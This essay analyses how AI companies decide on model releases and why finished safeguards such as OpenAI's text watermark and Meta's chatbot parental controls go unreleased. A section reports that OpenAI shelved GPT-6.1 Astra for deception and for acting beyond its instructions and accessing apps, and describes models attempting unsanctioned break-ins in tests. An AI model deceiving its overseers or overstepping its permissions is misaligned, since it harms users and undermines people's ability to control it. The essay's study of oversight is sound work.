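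These rules were still in use in 2026. In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks and refers readers to the older document for details of who approves deployments (OpenAI, 2026). It adds that the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee severe risks for the purposes of EU law.

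OpenAI has been slower to update the framework than it expected. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the higher of its two danger levels. By August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes extra precautions the company had already taken, but still refers to the revision as future work.

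### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to see that the company follows the policy. If they decide to go ahead, they must show their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the launch. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the details may have changed.

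Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, a model that reaches a danger threshold can go on general release only after an internal governance body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. The February 2025 version mentioned several councils that might review the company's response. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a third version that September, which covers a wider range of risks and describes a more detailed assessment process.

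Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 leaves the decision to a leadership team. After research and product teams assess the remaining risk, the leaders can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta doesn't list the members of this team.

| Developer and policy | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the board sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | Briefings on major releases, and any reports it requires |
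| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff, with internal and outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody specified | The decision and evidence, before launch |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Nobody specified | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Nobody specified | Not specified |

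A board can normally overrule a chief executive, even if the company's safety policy doesn't mention this power. But this power is weak at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who opposed him.

### No one has the job of releasing a stand-alone safeguard

All four policies cover who may approve or stop a model, but none makes anyone responsible for deciding whether to release a safeguard that no launch depends on, such as a text watermark for a chatbot already on the market.

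Some of OpenAI's provisions come close to settling who decides whether to release a safeguard. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend longer-term changes or investments, but only those needed to keep risks from upcoming models acceptable. Leadership is responsible for funding additional work on safeguards "where necessary". The board can order a different course of action, which could include releasing a watermark. But it uses that power when it reviews a decision, so if nobody has made a decision about a tool, the board may have nothing to review.

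The policies also set a high threshold for harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Essay cheating and fake product reviews fall far below that. Political persuasion might have come close, but OpenAI removed it from the framework's tracked risks in 2025. When it explained the removal, OpenAI mentioned its support for industry standards and state laws on tracing where content comes from, so it treated such tracing as a matter for policies outside the framework.

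The newer governance document has a lower threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations. OpenAI writes there that measures such as monitoring after deployment may suit this risk better than testing models beforehand. The document doesn't mention text watermarks for this risk or make anyone responsible for proposing them, though they are arguably such a measure, since they could help researchers trace propaganda.

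Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. A company that releases a model that helps people build weapons may be unable to undo the damage, whereas a company that holds back a watermark can still release it next month. Safeguards can also cause harm, for example when a detector wrongly flags a student's essay. And people can have the power to release a safeguard even if no clause grants it. OpenAI's chief executive could presumably order the release of a watermark at any time, and product managers surely approve minor filters without consulting the board.

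Nobody has to decide whether to release a finished safeguard. A planned model launch has a date, a report and a person who must say yes or no, while a finished watermark has these only if someone creates them. Under OpenAI's framework, the safety group can't hold up a launch indefinitely, but no similar rule stops a product team from holding up a safeguard.

Astra shows how differently a company can treat safeguards when a launch depends on them. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and from then on it monitored every use of Astra with tools inside the company. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. The company accepted that they would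 sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A product team that wants to launch a model has a strong reason to help with safeguards like these, but that reason doesn't extend to a watermark, because the model can launch without one.

OpenAI has also given relatively junior staff the right to stop work. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This applies Jensen and Meckling's argument sensibly, since the people on call have the knowledge and no time to pass it up the hierarchy. Doubt leads to a safer result under this rule, whereas doubt about an unreleased safeguard usually leaves users without it.

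### OpenAI stops GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI used its power to stop a model in September 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the newer model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September, after the Journal's report appeared, that it would not release the model.

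Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. These faults matter more in a model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI had written at the start of the month that a model as capable as Astra could cause serious harm by acting on its own, even if no user had bad intentions. It said such a model therefore needed a very high standard of alignment, meaning that it reliably behaves as its developers intend.

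The decision seems to have been costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news broke a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A company that only pretended to have a safety bar would probably have found a way to pass this model. But GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI gave up only an improvement to its best product, and it said it would build future versions on the same base model. Jackson also points out that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, which counts against the view some sceptics would take that the announcement was a publicity stunt.

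Outsiders still know little about how OpenAI reached the decision. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and Altman or a delegate would have decided. Jain's explanation covers the reasons for the decision but not whether OpenAI followed this process, whether anyone disagreed or whether the board took part. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such choices. In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

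The standard for release is also unclear. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In one of OpenAI's tests, an earlier model tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Yet Jackson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The two sets of tests used different tasks, so both results may be right, but a release decision can depend heavily on which tests the decision-maker sees.

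Jackson concludes that governments, not companies, should decide whether such models are safe enough to release, because companies have strong financial reasons to be reckless and a rival may not show the same restraint. That argument is about what companies will do over many decisions, so one careful decision doesn't refute it. A government power to block models would do little about shelved safeguards unless officials could also require a particular safeguard. People are also less likely to notice the absence of a watermark they never knew existed than the absence of a model they expected.

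### Meta's chatbot parental controls

In January 2026, a court made public staff messages from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. One Meta employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", referring to the company's generative AI products, but that the GenAI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision", according to Engadget. Other documents indicated that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, Reuters reported.

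These messages concern a proposal that was refused, not a finished tool, and are second-hand evidence of who refused it. The employee was reporting what the GenAI leaders had said about Zuckerberg, and they might have been passing on a clear instruction, stretching an unrelated remark, or using his name to end an argument. Staff would have had the same experience in each case. A manager who controls access to the chief executive can have a lot of real authority, because people below can't easily check what the chief executive wants.

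If the messages are accurate, nobody in the chain had both a reason to support the controls and the right to approve them. The safety staff could only propose them, and the GenAI leaders, who were responsible for the product, could pass the proposal up or reject it. Meta's frontier framework would not have helped, even if it had existed in March 2024, because it concerns catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

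Meta has accused the state of cherry-picking. According to the documents, Zuckerberg also opposed explicit conversations between chatbots and minors, which partly supports a more favourable account. He may have thought that restricting what the chatbots could say made a parental switch unnecessary. That would be reasonable if the restrictions worked, but a Wall Street Journal investigation in April 2025, cited by Engadget, found that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with minors. The newspaper also reported that Zuckerberg had wanted looser limits on the chatbots. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had neglected protections for young people.

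In October 2025, about 19 months after the messages, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters, which was close to what the staff had apparently asked for. Meta still had not released the new controls when it suspended teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026. Meta said that parents could already see whether their teenagers had been chatting with AIs on Instagram, but this gave parents much less control than being able to block the chats.

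The suspension protected teenagers more completely than parental controls would have, but it also removed the characters for families who were happy with them. Meta could have suspended access in 2024 without building anything, so the lack of a finished parental control doesn't explain why it kept the characters open to teenagers then.

The lawsuit went to trial in February 2026. In March, a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and set civil penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. A judge was left to decide the state's separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance. The verdict concerned how Meta had treated and informed the public, so it did not establish who inside the company had rejected the parental controls.

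## How committees postpone a decision, and OpenAI's text watermark from 2022 to 2024

Meta's staff could name the person they believed had refused parental controls, but the press reports on OpenAI's text watermark don't describe a refusal on any particular day. People at the company discussed the tool, surveyed users, ran tests and discussed it again, while ChatGPT continued to produce text without the watermark.

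Most of what outsiders know about those discussions comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation of 4 August 2024, which drew on internal documents and unnamed insiders. *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the central passage. OpenAI's staff had debated the project for roughly two years. The tool had been ready for about a year, and an insider told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

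### From the first scheme to a finished tool

By that chronology, the debate began in the second half of 2022, but OpenAI had no finished tool to release until about August 2023. Only the period after that, roughly the second half of the debate, counts as shelving.

In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, a 2026 blog post, Aaronson dates his scheme to the autumn of 2022. At the end of that year, he said OpenAI would present the work in more detail within months, but The Decoder notes that it still had not done so by August 2024. This looks like an early postponement by the company, though Aaronson takes part of the blame. He writes that he never published a paper, and that by the time he sat down to write one, other researchers had already taken up his idea and improved on it.

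However, he gave many lectures on the scheme, including one at Anthropic, and discussed it on the AXRP podcast in April 2023, so anyone interested could learn how such a watermark would work. The "secret" in Daily Nous's headline was only that OpenAI had one ready to use, and what it had learned about the likely reaction.

OpenAI could act quickly against cheating when it wanted to. It launched its public classifier for AI-written text on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023) described the launch as an attempt to curb ChatGPT's reputation as a "freewheeling cheating machine".

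### The surveys of April 2023

OpenAI then surveyed opinion on detection, and Willison quotes the results from the Journal. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users that month, and 69% thought that people would face false accusations because of such a tool. Nearly 30% expected to use the chatbot less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a competitor did not.

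The two results are compatible, because the people in the first survey had little to lose from a detector, while many in the second had something to lose. Both results are hard to interpret without the full questionnaire. A margin of four to one could mean 80% in favour and 20% against, or 40% in favour, 10% against and half with no opinion.

Some coverage also overstated the 30% figure. BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024) opens by saying that about a third of users would stop using the chatbot, although it gives the correct wording further down. Infosecurity Magazine describes the respondents as loyal users and reports that a watermark would put off almost a third of them, chiefly because it could expose cheats and plagiarists. The question reported in the Journal was whether people would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a competitor did not. The answer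 is therefore an estimate of how users would react if OpenAI adopted a watermark before its competitors. It does not show how they would behave if every major chatbot marked its text, and people who tell a pollster that they will use a product less do not always do so.

The 69% figure may partly reflect when the survey was run. In April 2023, OpenAI's public detector was the error-prone classifier, and users who had read about it had good reason to expect false accusations from the next detector too. OpenAI could have explained that a watermark makes fewer such errors and then surveyed users again. None of the press accounts mentions a second survey, and by the summer of 2024 the first was more than a year old.

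### The quality test and the June meeting

One argument against release was that watermarking might make ChatGPT's writing worse. Aaronson had spent 2022 and 2023 explaining why it need not, since his scheme leaves the odds of each word unchanged. OpenAI tested this in 2024 and found no loss of quality. The test was reasonable even though the mathematics had predicted the result, because engineers can introduce faults when they build the real system. It is less clear why OpenAI ran the test so long after the tool was ready.

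Staff also had to decide who should get the detector. According to BGR, the worry was that bad actors would work out the technique if too many people had access. Staff discussed offering the detector to educators, or to outside companies that help schools and businesses identify AI-written work. Nobody has reported that they chose between these options.

OpenAI already had a working tool and a good result on quality by early June 2024, when the last discussion before the Journal's report took place. The Decoder reports that participants decided to evaluate less controversial alternatives. They also wanted an internal plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation on the issue, because without one OpenAI would risk its "credibility as responsible actors".

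The discussion produced two new tasks, neither of which could show whether the watermark was good enough to release. There was a deadline for the legislative plan but none for releasing the watermark. Still, a company that sincerely wanted to release a watermark without losing users might well have begun with a plan for legislation. If a law required every company to mark its text, users could not switch to an unmarked rival, and the main finding against the watermark would no longer be a strong objection. Aaronson hoped that California would pass such a law, but the state's rules covered only audio and visual content.

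On the day of the Journal's report, OpenAI updated a blog post from May to say that its teams had developed a text watermarking method "that we continue to consider as we research alternatives". The update also gave the technical and fairness objections to the watermark and named metadata as one of the alternatives.

It was odd for OpenAI to wait for metadata, because it wrote that it was "too early to gauge" how effective that approach would be, while it already described the watermark as highly accurate. Cryptographically signed metadata can prove that an unaltered file came from ChatGPT, but a student who copies the text into an essay leaves the metadata behind and keeps the watermark. Teachers cared most about detecting ChatGPT text in student essays, and OpenAI held back a tool that could do this when the text was unedited while it studied one that probably could not.

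### Why groups put decisions off

Organisations often do this without anyone intending it. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Cohen, March and Olsen studied organisations, such as universities, whose members have unclear goals, only partly understand how the organisation works, and take part in its decisions only some of the time. Any meeting becomes a container into which people throw their current problems and favourite solutions. The outcome depends heavily on who attends and what else is happening that week.

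Cohen, March and Olsen distinguish three ways in which such an organisation makes a choice:

- By resolution, people work on the problems connected with the choice until they have solved them.
- By oversight, they choose quickly while everyone's problems are tied up elsewhere, so nobody raises them.
- By flight, the problems stay with the choice for a while and then move to another one that looks more promising. People can now make the first choice easily, but it solves nothing.

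They built a computer simulation with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems, and ran it for twenty rounds under many different conditions. Resolution was usually not the most common of the three. The exceptions were mainly cases where the rules made it hard for problems to move or the organisation had little to do. The choices that the simulated organisations never made were concentrated among the most important and the least important. These results follow from the rules the researchers wrote into the program, so they show what could happen in an organisation, not how often it does.

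It is plausible that OpenAI simply overlooked the watermark at its model launches. By the Journal's account, the watermark was ready when OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, but OpenAI did not watermark either model's text. Neither launch depended on the watermark, so each led to more unmarked text, whether or not anyone had considered watermarking it.

The June 2024 discussion resembles flight, in which a problem moves from one decision to another. Staff had linked the watermark decision to the problem that people could pass off ChatGPT's writing as their own. They then moved that problem to the search for alternatives and the plan for public opinion. The fit is imperfect because, under the model, the company should then have found the watermark decision easy to make, but OpenAI left it open.

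Psychologists have found a related tendency in individuals. In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Tversky and Shafir asked people to imagine passing a shop during a one-day sale. One group could buy a popular Sony CD player for $99, well below its list price, or wait and learn more about the models available, and 34% chose to wait. Another group could also buy a top-of-the-range Aiwa player for $169, also well below list price, and 46% chose to wait. Adding a second attractive offer made people less likely to buy anything, even though the Sony was as good a bargain as before.

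When the second player was an inferior Aiwa at its regular price of $105, only 24% waited, so the number of options was not the cause. People put off the decision when each option was better in some way, and went ahead when they had an easy reason to choose one.

Tversky and Shafir found the same pattern with real rewards. People who had earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire could swap the money for a metal pen worth a little more, and 75% did. When others could choose between the metal pen and a pair of plastic ones, only 47% swapped the money for either. In another experiment, people chose between two gambles or two student flats, and could ask for a further option at some cost. They asked for one 64% of the time when each option was better in some respect, compared with 40% when one was clearly better overall.

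That last experiment is the closest to OpenAI's position. The surveys had given the company a good reason to release the watermark and a good reason not to, and its staff responded by asking for more options. But someone choosing a CD player in a questionnaire has a few seconds and nothing at stake, while OpenAI had months, expert staff and a lot of money at stake. Waiting can also be sensible for a shopper, because a second bargain suggests that bargains are common. The experiments make it more believable that intelligent people would keep putting off a decision like this one, but they can't show that OpenAI's staff did so for the same reason.

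### When several people must agree

A finished tool can also stall because too many people have to approve it, even if each of them is decisive and well informed. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz compare two ways of screening projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as when an inventor can keep approaching investors until one says yes. Because reviewers make mistakes, a hierarchy tends to reject more good projects, while a polyarchy tends to accept more bad ones.

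Suppose five reviewers, for example from security, law, policy, product and communications, judge a safeguard independently. Each approves a good tool with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. If all five must approve, a good tool passes about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and a bad one about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If one approval is enough, a good tool fails only once in 100,000 cases, but a bad one passes about 67% of the time.

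| Approvals needed | Good tool passes | Bad tool passes |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 0.03% |
| At least four | 92% | 0.7% |
| At least three | 99% | 6% |
| Any one | More than 99.9% | 67% |

Requiring all five reviewers to approve therefore blocks four good tools in ten, even though each reviewer is right about nine good tools in ten. If the company required only four approvals, it would release 33 more of every 100 good tools and fewer than one more of every 100 bad ones. Assuming half of the tools under review are good, unanimity is the better rule only if a bad release does more than about 50 times as much harm as a good release does good. That might be true of a model that could help someone build a weapon, but it is much less plausible for a text watermark with a restricted detector.

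Real reviewers are not independent, because they read the same survey and sit in the same meetings. If the five always agreed, the good tool would pass 90% of the time and the bad one 20%, the same as with a single reviewer. Most committees presumably fall between full independence and full agreement.

In the model, a missing approval counts as a rejection, but in a company a doubtful reviewer seldom has to reject anything. The reviewer can ask for another study, which postpones the decision to a later meeting. Suppose each of the five reviewers is satisfied with probability 0.7 at any given meeting. All five are satisfied at about 17% of meetings, so on average the tool passes at the sixth. If the committee meets every three months, approval comes more than a year after the first meeting, even though nobody has voted against the tool. The wait would be longer still if one reviewer had an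 objection that no study could remove.

### When waiting is worth it

Delay can still be rational. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop wild land when its value if preserved is still uncertain. Developing the land rules out preserving it later, while waiting keeps both options open. A decision-maker who expects to learn more should therefore demand a higher return before doing something irreversible. OpenAI could make the same argument about a watermark, since it might learn something next year that it would wish it had known before releasing one.

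Whether a company should release a tool now or study it first depends heavily on whether it can reverse the release. Suppose one more year of study would reveal for certain whether a tool is good or bad. A good tool brings 20 units of benefit in each year of use, a bad tool does 20 units of harm, and the tool would be in use for five years. If the company can withdraw the tool after a year, a bad tool does only 20 units of harm in total, and immediate release is better on average when the chance of a bad tool is below 50%. If the company can't withdraw it, the harm rises to 100 units, and immediate release is better only when that chance is below about 17%.

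Those figures include the benefits to everybody. A watermark's benefits go largely to teachers, readers and honest students, who pay OpenAI nothing for it. Suppose the company receives only a tenth of the benefit of a good tool (2 units a year) but suffers all the harm of a bad one. The next table gives the highest chance that the tool is bad at which immediate release still makes sense.

| Whose benefits count | The company can withdraw the tool after a year | The company can't withdraw it |
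|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 50% | 17% |
| The company's only | 9% | 2% |

If there were a 20% chance that the tool was bad and the company could withdraw it, the public would benefit from immediate release, but the company would benefit from waiting. The company could be honest about the evidence and still wait too long, because each year of delay mostly harms people outside it. The same reasoning would apply the following year if any serious doubt remained.

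The example is unfair to the company because it leaves out the harm that bad tools do to outsiders, such as a student falsely accused of cheating. A company that ignored these harms as well as the benefits to outsiders would be less cautious than it appears in the table. Whether a company is too cautious or not cautious enough depends on which consequences it feels more strongly.

If a good watermark would instead drive customers away, no evidence that it works could make releasing it profitable for the company. Further study would not help the company decide, though outsiders would see the same meetings and hear the same statements about weighing risks.

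The value of waiting depended partly on how hard a release would have been to undo. Technically, OpenAI could have stopped marking new text at any time. Old text would have kept its marks, but if OpenAI had closed the detector, people outside the company would have had no practical way to read them. It had already withdrawn one detector, the 2023 classifier. The commercial effects might have lasted longer, because users who had left for a rival would not necessarily have returned. Some of the missing information, such as how teachers treat a flagged essay, was also hard to get without some kind of trial, and waiting is much less useful when the evidence will arrive only after a release.

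### Which explanation fits the watermark

Aaronson writes in his 2026 post that OpenAI's leadership "decided against deploying watermarking", mostly because it worried that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a model without a watermark. But OpenAI said in August 2024 that it was still considering the method, and Infosecurity Magazine describes the company's leadership as split over whether to release it.

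These accounts are closer than they seem. Leaders may have said no for the time being while discussions continued, or Aaronson may have summed up two years of hesitation by its result. Because he worked on the project, his account carries more weight than the articles that repeat the Journal's. But he also refers readers to the Journal for more detail, so some of what he believes about the leadership's reasons may come from its reporting.

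The quality test suggests that OpenAI was not mainly waiting for information. If it had been, a good result on one of the opponents' objections should have brought release closer, but staff looked for alternatives instead. Another year of study also could not have changed the fact that a determined person could remove the mark. The concern about users' reaction remained, and The Decoder describes the alternatives as "less controversial" rather than more accurate.

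Most likely, then, commercial worry caused the delay, and OpenAI kept postponing the decision because it also had public and internal reasons not to refuse outright. Daily Nous quotes the Journal as saying that employees wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and their desire to attract and keep users. Tversky and Shafir's results would predict such a delay when good reasons conflict. The case for serial approval is weaker. A rule that everyone must agree could explain why a split leadership didn't release the tool, but one undecided chief executive would explain it equally well, and nobody has reported how many people had to approve the watermark.

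Several missing facts could change this assessment. The available accounts don't identify who took part in the June discussion, who argued for release, or whether OpenAI wrote the plan it wanted by the autumn. Aaronson gives no date for the decision he describes. If a memo from 2023 recorded a firm no, the case would be a refusal rather than a deferral, and the later surveys and tests would have to be interpreted differently. In August 2026, two years after the Journal's report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI intended to start marking its text under a European code of practice but seemed likely to miss the deadline.

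### Media Manager, a tool with a date

OpenAI set itself a public deadline for another tool, Media Manager, which it announced on 7 May 2024. On the same day, it published the post to which it later added its statement on the watermark. *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) describes Media Manager as a tool that would let creators tell OpenAI what they own and whether it may use their works to train AI. OpenAI wanted to have the tool in place "by 2025" and hoped it would set a standard for the industry.

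The company repeated the promise to the US government within weeks. In a letter dated 4 June, *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024), OpenAI told the Copyright Office that it planned to launch Media Manager in early 2025 and offer it to copyright owners worldwide. It was designing the tool to recognise a work by how it looks or sounds, because other people could remove the work's metadata. Two months later OpenAI named metadata as a promising alternative to the text watermark. The company plainly knew that metadata could be removed, but the two positions don't contradict each other because the tools have different purposes.

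OpenAI did not release Media Manager on time. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) quotes a former employee who told the news site TechCrunch, "I don't remember anyone working on it." OpenAI had last commented in August 2024, when a spokesperson said the tool was still in development. PetaPixel published its article on 6 January 2025, which was slightly too early to judge the tool late by the timeline in the letter to the Copyright Office. But OpenAI does not appear to have launched Media Manager or announced a new date since then.

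OpenAI had finished the watermark but had not set a release date for it. Media Manager did have a release date, but hardly anyone was building it, if the former employee is right, so OpenAI did not shelve a finished tool as it had with the watermark. A public deadline evidently doesn't guarantee a release when nobody has the staff to meet it and missing it carries no penalty. Still, the deadline gave outsiders a date to check, and photographers knew by early 2025 that the company was late. Teachers had no way of knowing in 2023 that there was a watermark to wait for.

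A more sympathetic explanation for the failure is that the project may have been harder than OpenAI expected. A lawyer told TechCrunch that it was ambitious, noting that even platforms as large as YouTube and TikTok struggle to identify copyrighted material and that the law differs from place to place. But if difficulty were the only reason, OpenAI would probably have explained the problem or set a later date.

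Some critics opposed the tool in the form OpenAI proposed. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights over AI training, objected that creators would have to do the work of opting out, that most would never hear of the tool, and that OpenAI could cite it in its own defence. A company can cite an announced tool this way for a time even if it never releases it, and a delay does the company little harm while it keeps training models. OpenAI had earlier offered photographers a way to opt out of training for its image generator, but they had to submit each picture separately, with a detailed description.

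## When safeguards cost growth

OpenAI lost little by leaving Media Manager unreleased. Other safeguards reduce product use as soon as they work. After surveying users, OpenAI feared its watermark would do this, and Facebook has measured such drops in live tests. How a company responds depends partly on what it rewards its staff for.

### A worker with two tasks

Two economists, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined what happens when an employer rewards one part of a job more strongly than another. In a small version of their model, a worker divides effort between growth (t1) and safety (t2). The effort costs the worker

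½(t1² + t2²) + g·t1·t2

in time and fatigue. The number g, between 0 and 1, measures how far work on one task makes work on the other harder. The employer rewards each unit of growth effort with b1 and each unit of safety effort with b2. A reward can be money, promotion or the boss's approval.

The worker puts more into each task until the last unit of effort costs as much as it earns. For growth, that happens where t1 + g·t2 = b1, and for safety where t2 + g·t1 = b2. Solving the two equations gives

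t2 = (b2 − g·b1)/(1 − g²)

so a higher growth reward reduces safety effort whenever g is above zero.

Suppose g is 0.4, the safety reward is 0.5 and the growth reward is 1. The worker puts 0.95 units of effort into growth and 0.12 into safety. If the employer raises the growth reward to 1.25, safety effort falls to zero, although the safety reward hasn't changed and nobody has told the worker to neglect safety. To keep safety effort at 0.12, the employer would also have to raise the safety reward to 0.6. If g were zero, safety effort would stay at 0.5 whatever the growth reward.

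An employer who cares about safety may still reward it weakly because safety is hard to measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model, the employer sees only a noisy measure of each kind of effort, and the worker dislikes risk. Tying pay to that measure makes the worker's income uncertain, and the employer has to compensate the worker for the risk. Suppose there is a single task, where effort t costs the worker ½t² and brings the employer a benefit of t. The best reward per unit of measured effort is then 1/(1 + rσ²), where r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. If r is 1, the best reward is 0.8 when the variance is 0.25, but only 0.2 when it is 4.

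Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better to weaken the reward for the task that is easy to measure, so that it doesn't crowd out the one that is harder to measure, or can give the two tasks to different people.

The model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with the measurements and that the worker knows both rewards. The small version also leaves out conscience, though b2 could include the satisfaction of doing safety work well. More seriously, the model concerns effort, while a finished safeguard mainly needs someone to decide whether to release it. The same rewards distort that decision. A manager with rewards of 1 for growth and 0.5 for safety gains from releasing a safeguard only if it adds more than two units of safety for each unit of growth lost. If the growth reward is 1.25, the safeguard must add more than 2.5 units. Hiring a separate safety team doesn't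 solve this, because a manager judged on growth may still decide whether to release what the team builds.

### What a live experiment can detect

A/B tests make the imbalance worse because they measure visits far more precisely than serious harm. A company might give a safeguard to a million users for a week and compare them with a million others. If users average ten visits a week, with a standard deviation of ten, and the safeguard reduces visits by 1%, the difference between the groups will be about seven times as large as chance typically produces, which is clear evidence that visits fell.

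Suppose the safeguard also halves a serious harm that would otherwise happen to one user in 100,000 during the test. The company should expect ten cases in the group without the safeguard and five in the group with it, a gap only 1.3 times what chance alone would typically produce. To detect the effect reliably, the company would need nearly five million users in each group and some way of recognising every case. An honest analyst would therefore report that the safeguard clearly reduces growth, but that its effect on harm is uncertain.

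### Facebook's ranking test and its withheld report

A company can avoid part of this problem by measuring something more common than serious harm. In 2020 Facebook asked users which posts were "bad for the world" and tested reducing the reach of those posts. The stricter version lowered visits and time spent on the site, according to Gizmodo's summary of a New York Times report. Facebook then rolled out a milder version that had a smaller effect on both.

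This was a partial release in which Facebook limited the strength of the safeguard instead of the number of people who got it. It fits the two-task model unusually well because Facebook had evidence of both the safety benefit and the drop in visits when it chose. The weaker version was still better than doing nothing. But outsiders can't tell whether the safety Facebook gave up was large or small relative to the loss it avoided without knowing how far visits fell under the stronger version and how many more bad posts users saw under the weaker one.

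Facebook's executives did answer questions about a related change. Around the US election that November, the company temporarily gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers, and employees asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay. In The New York Times' *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020), Guy Rosen, head of Facebook's integrity division, said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent. John Hegeman, who oversaw the news feed, said Facebook would study and learn from its experiments even if it rolled them back. Those are reasonable defences of ending an emergency measure, but they don't explain why Facebook preferred the weaker version of the other change.

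A transparency tool can threaten a company's reputation without changing the product. In 2021 Facebook prepared a report on the most widely viewed posts in the United States from January to March. The top link was a news story suggesting that a COVID-19 vaccine might have been involved in a doctor's death, according to NPR reporting carried by Michigan Public (2021). Executives debated publishing the report and decided not to.

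In August, Facebook published a report on the following quarter, in which the most popular posts tended to be harmless, such as recipes and cute animals. Rosen said the company had been on a long journey to become "by far the most transparent platform on the internet". Two days after that report appeared, the New York Times revealed that the earlier one existed. Internal emails showed that executives had held it back because they worried it would make the company look bad, according to the Times article in Qatar Tribune, *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*.

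Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, acknowledged the decision and gave a different reason: "there were key fixes to the system we wanted to make". He posted a link to the report the next day. The link later expired, but Hendrix (2021) published a copy in *Document*.

Both reasons could have played a part. A first report of this kind may well contain errors, and a company has good reason to correct them before publishing. But Facebook released the report within a day of the Times story, so any problems didn't prevent publication. It could have published the report in the spring with a note about its weaknesses. The emails are also better evidence of motive than a statement made after the leak, because the executives wrote them while they were deciding.

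### Instagram's default settings

Facebook's ranking change required research and engineering, but some safeguards only require choosing a default setting. Plaintiffs suing Meta allege that in 2019 the company explored making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, then dropped the idea because it might reduce engagement. *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018*, a post on the security company Malwarebytes' blog, summarises this allegation. KOAA, a Colorado television station, reports that the wider set of claims comes from a partly unsealed brief in a federal court in northern California. Meta denies the allegations and says the plaintiffs have quoted its documents selectively.

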